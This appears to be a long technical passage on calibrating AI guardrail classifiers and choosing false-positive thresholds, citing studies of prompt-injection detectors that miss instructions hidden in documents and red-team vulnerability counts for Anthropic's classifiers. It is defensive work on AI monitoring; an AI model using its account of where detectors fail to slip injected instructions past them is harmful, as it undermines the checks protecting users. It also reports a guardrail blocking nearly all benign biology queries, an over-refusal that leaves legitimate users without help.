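Temperature scaling works much better when the calibration data resembles the test data. Liu and colleagues refitted the temperature for three guardrails on just 100 training examples from WildGuardMix, a public set of prompts and answers, and tested it on the separate test set. The XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard's ECE on prompts from 28.6% to 26.0%, while the new one lowered it to 19.9%. For Llama Guard 3's judgments of answers, the XSTest temperature raised the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the new one lowered it to 8.6%.

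When Hu fitted a temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, the ECE of the general models fell to between a third and a sixth of its original value. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all of these models had been overconfident. In Na's work on guardrails for images and text, applying a single temperature cut the ECE of a guardrail that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%.

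### Why better probabilities don't catch more harm

Temperature scaling can't change which of two inputs scores higher, because if *z* is larger for one input than for another, so is *z*/*T*. Any threshold on the old scores therefore has a counterpart on the new ones that flags exactly the same inputs. At *T* = 2, for example, a threshold of 0.90 on the old scores corresponds to 0.75 on the new ones. Any other strictly increasing correction also leaves the available operating points unchanged.

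An operator who corrects the scores but forgets to convert the threshold changes the operating point. If the threshold stays at 0.90 in this example, the guardrail flags only inputs that used to score 0.988 or higher. Only a threshold of 0.5 needs no conversion, because it corresponds to a *z* of zero, which is still zero when divided by the temperature. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, an attack that tries to redirect an AI system from its task by placing instructions in the text it reads. Fitting a temperature reduced one detector's ECE from 1.14% to 0.52%, but did not change how many benign prompts resembling attacks it wrongly flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

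Contextual and batch calibration multiply the odds of harm by a constant, so they also preserve the ranking if the constant is the same for every input. They change decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but an operator who can move the threshold could get the same decisions from the original score.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two inputs, but it can give them the same value. In the five-input example, the third and fourth inputs had different scores and now both have 0.5, so no threshold can separate them. On a larger set, one step might cover the 300 highest-scoring benign inputs, and any threshold would then flag all of them or none. The operator can avoid this by reporting the isotonic value as the probability and setting the threshold on the original score, but none of these corrections can deliver a chosen FPR if the original score takes only a few values.

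Corrections that differ between inputs can change the ranking. Suppose an operator fits a temperature of 1 for English and 3 for Thai. An English prompt with *z* = 2 ranks below a Thai prompt with *z* = 3 before correction, but above it afterwards, when their values are 2 and 1. If the guardrail was more overconfident in Thai, the new order may be better, and the detection rate at a given FPR may rise. It may also fall, so the operator has to measure both rates again. The same applies to batch calibration if the operator recalculates the average every hour and compares scores from different hours.

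### When the attacks change

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) examined how prompt-injection detectors score unfamiliar attacks. The study tested ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold with a 1% FPR on ordinary prompts and applied it unchanged to five kinds of data: direct injections, jailbreak prompts, benign prompts full of suspicious words, and two sets of documents with an instruction added at the end. The added instructions inserted a scam or misinformation in one set and dictated the form of the output, such as emoji or a cipher, in the other.

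Biswas's main measure, severity, is the average of one minus the score over the set *M* of missed attacks:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i)$$

Across detectors and attacks, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, while severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to estimate it. The detectors gave the attacks they missed almost no chance of being attacks. But severity had little room to vary. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so severity can't be lower than one minus the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored on average 2 to 30 times below the threshold, so they weren't near misses.

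A second comparison shows that ECE can be low even when a detector misses attacks. It uses a version of ECE that compares the score, instead of the confidence in the verdict, with the share of attacks in each bin. For the larger Prompt Guard on the documents with scams and misinformation, this ECE was 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 over the attacks alone. The set had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have had an ECE of 0.072.

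A high error on attacks alone doesn't prove that a detector's probabilities are wrong. In that set, 7.2% of inputs are attacks, so a detector that gave every input a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. This error does show how low the attacks score, which matters to an operator.

Biswas didn't fit any probability corrections, but did test new thresholds, which didn't help with the hijacking instructions. At the original threshold, the larger Prompt Guard missed 69% of them and wrongly flagged 14.5% of the benign documents. Setting the threshold for a 1% FPR on those documents raised its miss rate to 96%, and ProtectAI-v2's to 99%. The two detectors' AUROCs on this set were 0.63 and 0.42, so their scores didn't reliably rank hijacking instructions above benign documents. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that Biswas prompted to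 act as a detector, missed 81% of the hijacking instructions at its original threshold. But its AUROC was 0.91 and its FPR only 0.1%, so a lower threshold should catch many more.

A follow-up experiment suggests why no correction of the score would fix ProtectAI-v2. The model gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were part of a document. A correction based only on the score can't distinguish the instructions in documents, which are attacks, from harmless text that also scores 0.07.

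The evidence is discouraging for corrections fitted on one kind of input and used on another. The temperatures that Liu and colleagues fitted on XSTest lowered the average ECE on jailbreak prompts only from 54.0% to 52.1%. Contextual calibration, which isn't fitted to any attack, gave a lower average ECE of 43.3%.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) fitted a temperature for Prompt Guard 2 on 2,000 examples and tested it on 47,611 others, of which 88.2% were attacks. The larger Prompt Guard's ECE, calculated from scores as in Biswas, fell from 0.821 to 0.571. The average score of missed attacks rose from 0.01 to 0.29, but the detector still missed 93% of all attacks at a threshold of 0.5. No temperature could have brought the ECE below about 0.36, because nearly all the attacks scored under 0.5 and temperature scaling can't raise a score past that point. For GPT-5.5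 acting as a judge, a fitted temperature raised the ECE from 0.221 to 0.269.

Even Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, was poorly calibrated on the same data, with an ECE of 0.541 without any correction.

### Correcting for prevalence

Some of the error on a test set with 88% attacks comes from the unusual mix. If only the prevalence differs between two bodies of data, there is an exact correction. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is harmful are the prevalence odds multiplied by how much more often harmful inputs get that score than benign ones do. A new prevalence changes only the first factor. With π₀ for the prevalence in the calibration data, π₁ for the prevalence in the traffic and *p* for a calibrated score,

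$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

A calibrated score of 0.9 from a benchmark where half of the inputs are harmful corresponds to a probability of about 0.9% that an input is harmful in traffic where 0.1% are. The formula gets this by dividing the score's odds of 9 to 1 by 999.

| Score at 50% prevalence | Probability of harm at 0.1% prevalence |
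|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

The correction adds a constant to the logit *z*, here ln(1/999), or about −6.9. It is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change the ranking. It suits LLaDA-Guard because that guardrail's score is an estimate of how much better "unsafe" explains the text than "safe" does, and its published probabilities are based on equal prevalence. The correction can't help with a score that has rounded to exactly 1, because its odds are infinite at any prevalence.

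The formula is exact only if harmful and benign inputs each have the same score distribution in real traffic as in the calibration data. Benchmarks often break this condition because they include benign prompts written to look harmful, which are rare in ordinary use. If benign inputs in real traffic were only a tenth as likely to score 0.9 as those in the benchmark, the probability of harm at that score would be 8.3%, not 0.9%.

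The operator also needs to know the prevalence of harmful inputs in the traffic, which is hard to measure when harm is rare. If the prevalence is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the probability at a score of 0.9 is 2.6%. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about 30 harmful ones at 0.3% and 10 at 0.1%, and someone would have to label all 10,000 to find them.

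## Choosing the false-positive rate to aim for

Once the score is usable, the operator has to decide how many false flags to accept. They can either weigh the harm of a false flag against the harm of a miss, or set the number of false flags the service can handle and accept the resulting detection rate.

### Weighing the costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost for each input. Let *p* be the probability that an input is harmful, *c*_FP the cost of flagging a benign input and *c*_FN the cost of passing a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*_FP and passing has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

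$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the cut-off is a 1/51 probability of harm, or about 2%. The guardrail should then flag even requests that are 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan notes that a bank can similarly be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how bad each error is separately.

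Correct flags can also carry a loss. Suppose a reviewer reads every flag, which adds a loss of 2, a false flag adds another 1 for annoyance, and a miss has a loss of 50. The loss from flagging is then 3 if the input is benign and 2 if it is harmful, so the cut-off rises to 3/51, or about 6%.

The rule assumes that *p* is the actual probability that a request is harmful, so it needs probabilities calibrated for the traffic it is applied to. Correcting for the drop in prevalence from 50% in a benchmark to 0.1% in the traffic turns the 2% cut-off into a benchmark score of about 0.95. An operator who set the threshold at 0.02 on the benchmark score would flag requests with as little as a 1 in 49,000 chance of being harmful. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, limits the shortcut to calibrated models and to data that is representative and large enough.

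Where a classifier ranks inputs well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment. The operator adds up the cost of the mistakes at each threshold on labelled data and takes the cheapest. For *N* inputs, with prevalence π, FPR *F* and detection rate *D*, the total is

$$N\left[(1-\pi)\,F\,c_{FP} + \pi\,(1-D)\,c_{FN}\right]$$

We can now choose between the two thresholds discussed earlier for a service with a million requests a day. The lower threshold produces 9,990 false flags and 100 misses, and the higher one produces 999 false flags and 300 misses. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the weighted totals are 14,990 for the lower threshold and 15,999 for the higher one, so the lower one is slightly better. The higher one is better if a miss is less than about 45 times as bad.

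This sum depends on prevalence and the harm of an error only through their product. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best classifier stays the same as long as the ratio of these products for the two classes does. Published weights are therefore easy to misread if prevalence is ignored. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the FPR for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, and benign requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in a thousand were an attack, the weights would imply that a miss is about 100 times as harmful as a false flag, even though the weight on the FPR is ten times the weight on the miss rate.

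They had started with a weight of 1 on misses and raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe design they eventually selected, the two weightings gave these results on the test sets:

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign coding prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Benign security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Plainly written attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
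| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

### Fixing a budget

The budget rule sets the target FPR from the number of wrongful refusals the operator will accept or the number of flags its reviewers can read. If a service receives 999,000 benign requests a day and the operator will accept 500 wrongful refusals, the target is 0.05%. If reviewers can read 2,000 flags a day and the operator expects 700 of those to be correct, 1,300 can be false, so the target is 0.13%. The rule requires a score that ranks inputs well and a sample of benign traffic, but not calibrated probabilities or examples of harm. Cunningham and colleagues used a budget of this kind when they allowed their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

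A false-positive budget can be badly chosen because it doesn't account for how many more harmful requests the guardrail would catch if a few more false flags were allowed. Suppose a guardrail detects 5% of harmful requests at an FPR of 0.05% and 80% at 0.2%. On the same traffic, the looser budget produces about 1,500 extra false flags a day and catches 750 more harmful requests. The looser budget is better if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false flag, which is surely true for most harms. So even an operator who works from a budget should check the detection rate at FPRs just above and below it.

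The cost rule suits harms that are common enough to label in quantity and mild enough to weigh against false flags, such as spam or insults. It works poorly for rare catastrophes. If one miss is as bad as a million false flags, the cut-off is a probability of one in a million, and a calibration set of ordinary size is too small to distinguish that from one in ten thousand. A budget is more practical for these harms, and for services limited by their number of reviewers. Kramár and colleagues also sometimes used hard limits on the FPR, but found them confusing because the results jumped at the limit. These jumps make probes harder to compare, but matter much less to an operator running a single guardrail.

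### Message, conversation or user

A false-positive target of 0.1% is unclear unless the operator states what it is a percentage of. Guardrails usually make many checks, and each one is another chance of a false flag.

Suppose a guardrail checks every message for twelve categories of harm, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% in each. If all twelve checks wrongly flag the same messages, the guardrail flags 0.1% of benign messages in total. If their false positives never overlap, it flags 1.2%. If they are independent, the total is 1 − 0.999¹², or 1.19%, which is almost the maximum. To be sure of staying within 0.1% overall, an operator has to divide that 0.1% among the categories. Equal shares would be about 0.008% each, but a category with graver harms can have a larger share.

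The same thing happens over a conversation. With *k* independent checks at an FPR of *F*, the share of benign conversations with at least one flag is

$$1 - (1 - F)^k$$

If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless 40-message conversation has a 3.9% chance of at least one false flag. The true figure is usually lower, because false flags cluster. A nurse asking about overdoses may trigger the guardrail five times in one conversation, while someone planning a holiday never does. In 1,000 harmless conversations of 40 messages, a 0.1% rate produces about 40 false flags. They affect 40 conversations (4%) if each falls in a different one, but only eight (0.8%) if they come in clusters of five. The operator can't work out the amount of clustering from the rate per message, so they have to count flagged conversations directly.

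Users accumulate flags faster still.

| Unit | Checks | Share flagged at least once, if checks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 0.1% |
| Conversation of 40 messages | 40 | 3.9% |
| User with 25 such conversations a month | 1,000 | 63% |

Clustering also lowers the last figure, but it does so by giving the nurse flags that would otherwise be spread across other users. The right unit for the target depends on what a flag does. A rate per message is reasonable if a flag blocks one answer, but the target should be set per conversation if a flag ends the conversation, or per user if it suspends the account.

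Long inputs can raise the FPR because the guardrail makes many checks within a single message. Kramár and colleagues attached whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests, making prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One of their probes, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens anywhere in the text, flagged 1.1% of short coding prompts and 82% of the long ones. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens before taking the highest, and its FPR rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. The same problem arises when a guardrail checks an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does, because one flag stops the rest of the answer. The operator should calibrate such a guardrail on the highest score reached in each complete exchange.

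### Log, review or block

A service doesn't have to respond to every flag in the same way. The less an action bothers a benign user, the more false flags the operator can accept. Here is one possible set of budgets for 999,000 benign requests a day:

| Action | Effect on a benign user | Benign requests at or above the threshold | Number a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | None at the time | 2% | 19,980 |
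| Review | A person reads the exchange | 0.1% | 999 |
| Block | No answer | 0.01% | 100 |

All three thresholds apply to the same score, so the 100 blocked requests are also among the 999 and the 19,980. Nobody could read 19,980 logged requests a day, but software can find the accounts that appear in the log repeatedly.

The cost rule leads to the same pattern. Suppose a missed harmful request does 500 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 10. The service should then refuse requests whose probability of being harmful is above 10/510, or 2%. If it instead passes them to a weaker model that is no use to an attacker, and this does only 2 units of harm to a benign user, the cut-off falls to 2/502, or 0.4%, so the service can flag requests that are about a fifth as likely to be harmful.

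Anthropic accepted a high false-positive rate when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flags a biology request, the request is blocked from Fable 5 and a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers it instead. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It calls the blocked requests that are very likely benign a "safety margin". In a post on redeploying the model, Anthropic says it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that users would find it frustrating.

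By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Raising the threshold alone would have let through more of the requests Anthropic wants to block, but a better classifier can reduce false flags without doing so. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no detection rate.

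Actions can depend on the kind of request as well as the score. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and responds differently to each group. Fable 5 blocks prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests.

### Passing flags to a stronger check

Another mild action is to run a better guardrail. In a two-stage design, a first check that uses little compute runs on every request and escalates those it flags to a stronger check, which makes the decision. Suppose the first check escalates 98% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones, and the second flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the benign ones.

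| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated by the cheap check | 980 | 49,950 | 50,930 |
| Flagged by the strong check | 882 | 999 | 1,881 |

The combined rates are the products of the rates at each stage:

$$F = F_{\text{cheap}} \times F_{\text{strong}} = 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.1\%$$

$$D = D_{\text{cheap}} \times D_{\text{strong}} = 0.98 \times 0.90 = 88.2\%$$

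When a first check escalates requests to a stronger one, the strong check's rates must be measured on the escalated requests. Benign requests that the first check escalates tend to look harmful, so the strong check is more likely than average to flag them too. Suppose the strong check would flag 0.1% of all benign traffic if it ran alone, and the first check escalates 5% of benign traffic. Multiplying these rates gives a combined FPR of 0.005%, but this is correct only if the two checks' errors are independent. If the first check escalates every benign request that the strong one would flag, the combined FPR is still 0.1%.

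Putting a lightweight check in front of a stronger classifier can only lower detection, because the stronger classifier never sees the harmful requests that the check passes. The check's threshold should therefore be low enough to flag nearly all harmful requests, with its FPR limited by the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on what it flags. Cunningham and colleagues took this approach in their first two-stage system, setting the stronger classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone and the lightweight check's threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

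That cheap classifier escalated about 10% of traffic and cost about a third as much to run as the strong one. Screening a million requests therefore cost as much as running the strong classifier on 333,000 of them, and the escalated requests added another 100,000 runs. The cheap classifier accounted for more than three-quarters of the total cost. The next version replaced it with a probe that cost almost nothing to run and escalated 5.5% of traffic. That reduces the total from the equivalent of 433,000 strong-classifier runs to 55,000, a factor of about eight, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

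The newer system also uses the probe's score in the final decision. For each escalated exchange, it adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's and compares the sum with a threshold. Combining scores helps most when two guardrails make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

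Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe instead. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and only prompts in between go to a language model. The combined FPR is the share of benign prompts the probe flags plus the share the language model flags. If 0.05% of benign prompts score above the upper threshold, 8% fall in between and the language model flags 0.5% of those, the total is 0.05% + 0.04%, or 0.09%. Because the language model doesn't check prompts above the upper threshold, it can't wrongly clear attacks the probe has flagged, but it also can't correct the probe's false flags. In their tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped.

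### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published the most complete figures for a guardrail in production. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions:

| System | Share of production traffic refused | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 0.009 |
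| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 0.036% | 28 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.005 |

The newest system ran as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025, scoring live requests without acting on them. It would have refused fewer than 1% of the queries that the probe escalated.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries and describes it as an 87% drop from the original system. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so it's best read as a ceiling on the FPR. The 87% is measured from the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which is a rate per conversation, and a conversation can contain many queries. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the newest system refuses more often than the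 two before it. Even this comparison is rough, because the systems guarded different models at different times.

The vulnerability rates are based on few vulnerabilities. Testers found 13 serious ones in the oldest system, 2 in the exchange classifier, 5 in the two-stage version and 1 in the newest. The improvement over the oldest system is fairly convincing, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is hardly distinguishable from two in 226,000. The testers included outsiders, some recruited through a bounty programme. The refusal rates and computing costs are Anthropic's own measurements, which nobody outside the company can repeat without its traffic. The figures also do not include a detection rate on real traffic, because measuring it would require someone to find the harmful requests that the system passed.

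Google has put probes based on the work of Kramár and colleagues into public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, some built from user traffic, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates.

For Fable 5, Anthropic stated its rate in yet another unit, the share of sessions. At launch, the company said the fallback would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). Users soon reported that harmless requests triggered it. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* mentions an immunologist who triggered it with standard cancer terminology, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer got a downgrade for asking "What is protein?" DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows that outside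 evaluators also ran into the fallback, at a rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

These reports are consistent with the 5%. If 3% of sessions concern biology and the guardrail interrupts all of them and no others, the average is 3%, but biologists can't use the model for their work. Guardrails with the same average can also flag a group's requests at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two external classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. An operator who cares about such users needs a separate limit for them, measured on their benign requests, in addition to the limit for all traffic.

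## Setting the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate

For a target false-positive rate (FPR), the threshold is the score that this share of benign inputs reach or exceed. The operator has to estimate that score from a sample, so the actual FPR depends on how clean and large the sample is and how closely it resembles the traffic.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the scorer, meaning everything that can change a score: the guardrail's weights, its prompt, the number format and any averaging over repeated runs.
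2. Collect benign inputs that the guardrail's developers didn't use in training, and set some of them aside for step 5.
3. Score the rest with the frozen scorer and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Count down to the target share. With 10,000 inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 100th-highest score.
5. Apply the threshold to the inputs set aside and compare the realised FPR with the target.

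Benign inputs from the training data don't work for step 3 because the guardrail has already learned to give them low scores. A threshold set from them would be too low, and the FPR on new inputs would exceed the target. An operator who also trains the guardrail therefore has to split the benign data between training and calibration. Setting the threshold requires calibration data however good the guardrail is, but *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that controlling the FPR requires no minimum amount of training data. Too little training data lowers the detection rate instead.

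Berlin carried out the last step on a public set of credit-card transactions. He set thresholds on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked them on 139,315 others.

| Target FPR | Realised FPR |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% |
| 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The match at 0.01% is partly luck, because it comes from 13 flagged transactions and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. Berlin also split one dataset at random, so the check can reveal mistakes in the procedure but not a difference between the dataset and live traffic.

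The false-positive rate on the second set will usually differ somewhat from the rate on the first, since both sets are samples. With 6,400 benign inputs in each and a target of 1%, the threshold should flag about 64 inputs in the second set, but anything from about 41 to 87 (0.65% to 1.35%) would be unsurprising. If the operator moves the threshold because of this result, the second set becomes calibration data, and confirming the new threshold requires a third set.

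### Errors in the calibration set

Harmful inputs mislabelled as benign can push the threshold much too high, because they tend to score high and the threshold depends only on the highest scores. If 50 of the 10,000 "benign" inputs are harmful and all 50 score near the top, they take up half of the 100 places above the threshold. The threshold then flags only 50 of the 9,950 truly benign inputs, an FPR of 0.5% instead of 1%. With 90 such errors, the FPR falls to 0.1%. In the example of a service with a million requests a day, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% reduced the detection rate from 90% to 70%, so labelling errors in under 1% of the calibration set could let through 200 more harmful requests a day.

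A lower target FPR requires more accurate labels. At a target of 0.1%, only 10 of 10,000 inputs labelled benign score above the threshold, and ten mislabelled harmful inputs could account for all of them. For the same reason, unfiltered traffic can substitute for benign traffic only if harmful requests are rare compared with the target FPR. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and the operator sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of all traffic, or 1,000 requests in a million. If the guardrail catches half of the 1,000 harmful requests at that threshold, only 500 flags are false, and the FPR is about 0.05% instead of the intended 0.1%.

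Cleaning the calibration set by discarding the inputs the guardrail scores highest makes the threshold too low. If the operator removes the top 100 of 10,000 benign inputs because they "look harmful", the 1% threshold on the remaining 9,900 is the 99th-highest score, which was originally the 199th. The realised FPR is then about 2%. Calibration sets built from inputs that an older guardrail passed have the same defect. It is better for someone to read the few hundred highest-scoring inputs and judge them by the written policy without seeing their scores. Mistakes among lower-scoring inputs hardly affect the threshold, because those inputs fall below it anyway.

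Duplicates can distort the threshold too. Suppose 80 of the top 100 inputs are copies of one harmless prompt about rat poison, collected repeatedly by accident. Only 20 other inputs are above the threshold, so the FPR is about 0.2% in traffic where that prompt is rare. If the prompt really makes up 0.8% of traffic, perhaps because an app sends it automatically, the copies belong in the set. But the estimate is still less certain than the number of inputs suggests, because the copies provide information about only one prompt.

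Copies that appear in both the training and calibration data lower the threshold, and copies in both the calibration and confirmation data make the confirmation step too easy to pass. In *ConformalGuard*, a study of email filters, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) removed emails with identical text, then searched for copies that differed only in formatting and found 16 more that appeared in more than one of their sets.

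When several inputs have the same score, a threshold flags either all of them or none. Suppose there are 2,000 benign inputs, the target false-positive rate is 1%, and the inputs with the 11th- to 60th-highest scores are tied. The 20th-highest score is in that group, and a threshold equal to it flags 60 inputs, or 3%. A threshold just above it flags ten, or 0.5%. An operator who must stay within 1% has to use the higher threshold.

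### How many benign inputs it takes

Even a clean sample gives an imprecise threshold if few benign inputs score near it. Berlin derives a planning rule from the way the count of flagged inputs varies. If a threshold has a true FPR of *p*, the share it flags in a random sample of *n* benign inputs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, and because *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1. The half-width is therefore about 2√(*p*/*n*). If the operator wants this to be no more than a fraction *r* of the target, then

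$$2\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} = rp \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

For a margin of ±25%, *r* is 0.25, so a target of 1% requires 4 / (0.0625 × 0.01) = 6,400 benign inputs, and a target of 0.1% requires 64,000.

| Target FPR | ±50% | ±25% | ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Benign inputs above the threshold | 16 | 64 | 400 |

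The rule is easiest to remember from the last row. The relative margin of error depends on how many benign inputs score above the threshold, and 64 of them give ±25% at any target. An operator with 2,000 benign inputs and a 1% target has only 20 above the threshold, which gives a margin of 2/√20, or ±45%, so the true FPR could plausibly be from about 0.55% to 1.45%.

These figures assume that the inputs are independent. Messages from the same conversation tend to get similar scores, so 6,400 messages from 640 conversations give a less precise estimate than 6,400 messages from separate conversations. The rule also becomes inaccurate when only a few inputs score above the threshold, and Berlin recommends an exact binomial interval in that case.

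He also corrects a small bias. If the threshold is the *k*th-highest of *n* calibration scores, the calibration FPR is *k*/*n*, but the expected FPR on new inputs is *k*/(*n* + 1), because the *n* scores divide the scale into *n* + 1 gaps and a new benign score is equally likely to land in any of them. At a target of 0.1% with 50,000 inputs, Berlin's version of the correction changes the estimate by about 0.6% of its value, while sampling noise is about ±28%. More data therefore matters far more than the correction, but the gap argument also gives a guarantee that holds for any sample size.

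### The conformal p-value

Conformal methods turn a score into a guarantee by comparing each new input's rank with those of the calibration inputs. With *s*₁ to *s*ₙ for the benign calibration scores, the conformal p-value of a new input *x* is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The operator flags an input if its p-value is at most the target, α. With 2,000 calibration inputs, if 12 score at least as high as a new prompt, the prompt's p-value is 13/2,001, or 0.65%, and a guardrail with a 1% target flags it. If 40 do, the p-value is 2.05% and the prompt passes. A p-value of 0.65% means that a benign prompt would rarely rank so high, not that this prompt has a 0.65% chance of being benign.

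The guarantee is that a benign input has at most an α chance of getting a p-value of α or less. To prove it, suppose the new input is benign and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so that swapping it with any of them would make no difference to their joint distribution. Sort all *n* + 1 scores from highest to lowest. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to be in each of the *n* + 1 positions. In position *j*, it has *j* − 1 calibration scores above it, so its p-value is *j*/(*n* + 1). The guardrail flags it if *j* is at most α(*n* + 1), and the number of such positions is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. Therefore

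$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{benign}) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If the new score ties with some calibration scores, the formula counts all of them as at or above it. This can only raise the new input's p-value and make a flag less likely, so the guarantee still holds.

The proof works for any distribution of scores, but it requires new benign traffic to resemble the calibration inputs, so the guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes.

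In practice, the conformal rule is another way to choose a threshold. With 2,000 benign inputs and a target of 1%, α(*n* + 1) is 20.01, which rounds down to 20. The guardrail flags any input that scores above the 20th-highest benign score, and the chance of flagging a benign input is 20/2,001, or 0.9995%. If scores never tie, a threshold equal to the 20th-highest score gives the same chance. The conformal rule differs from careful counting mainly in that it never flags a group of tied scores that would push the false-positive rate over the target. It also shows when a sample is too small, because with fewer than 99 benign inputs the lowest possible p-value is above 1%, and a guardrail with a 1% target would flag nothing.

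### An average, or an assurance about one threshold

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but an operator usually draws one set and uses the resulting threshold for months. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how much the threshold's true FPR can vary from one calibration set to another. When no scores tie, the true FPR follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameters *l* and *n* + 1 − *l*, where *l* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down.

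For 2,000 inputs and a 1% target, the true false-positive rate (FPR) follows a Beta(20, 1981) distribution. Its mean is 1.00%, but there is a 47% chance that the true FPR is above 1% and about a 2% chance that it is above 1.5%. An operator who promised customers an FPR of at most 1% would break that promise almost half the time.

A threshold that meets a target false-positive rate (FPR) on a benign sample can still have a true FPR above the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this with 1,000 artificial datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the benign sample. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the sample, did no better.

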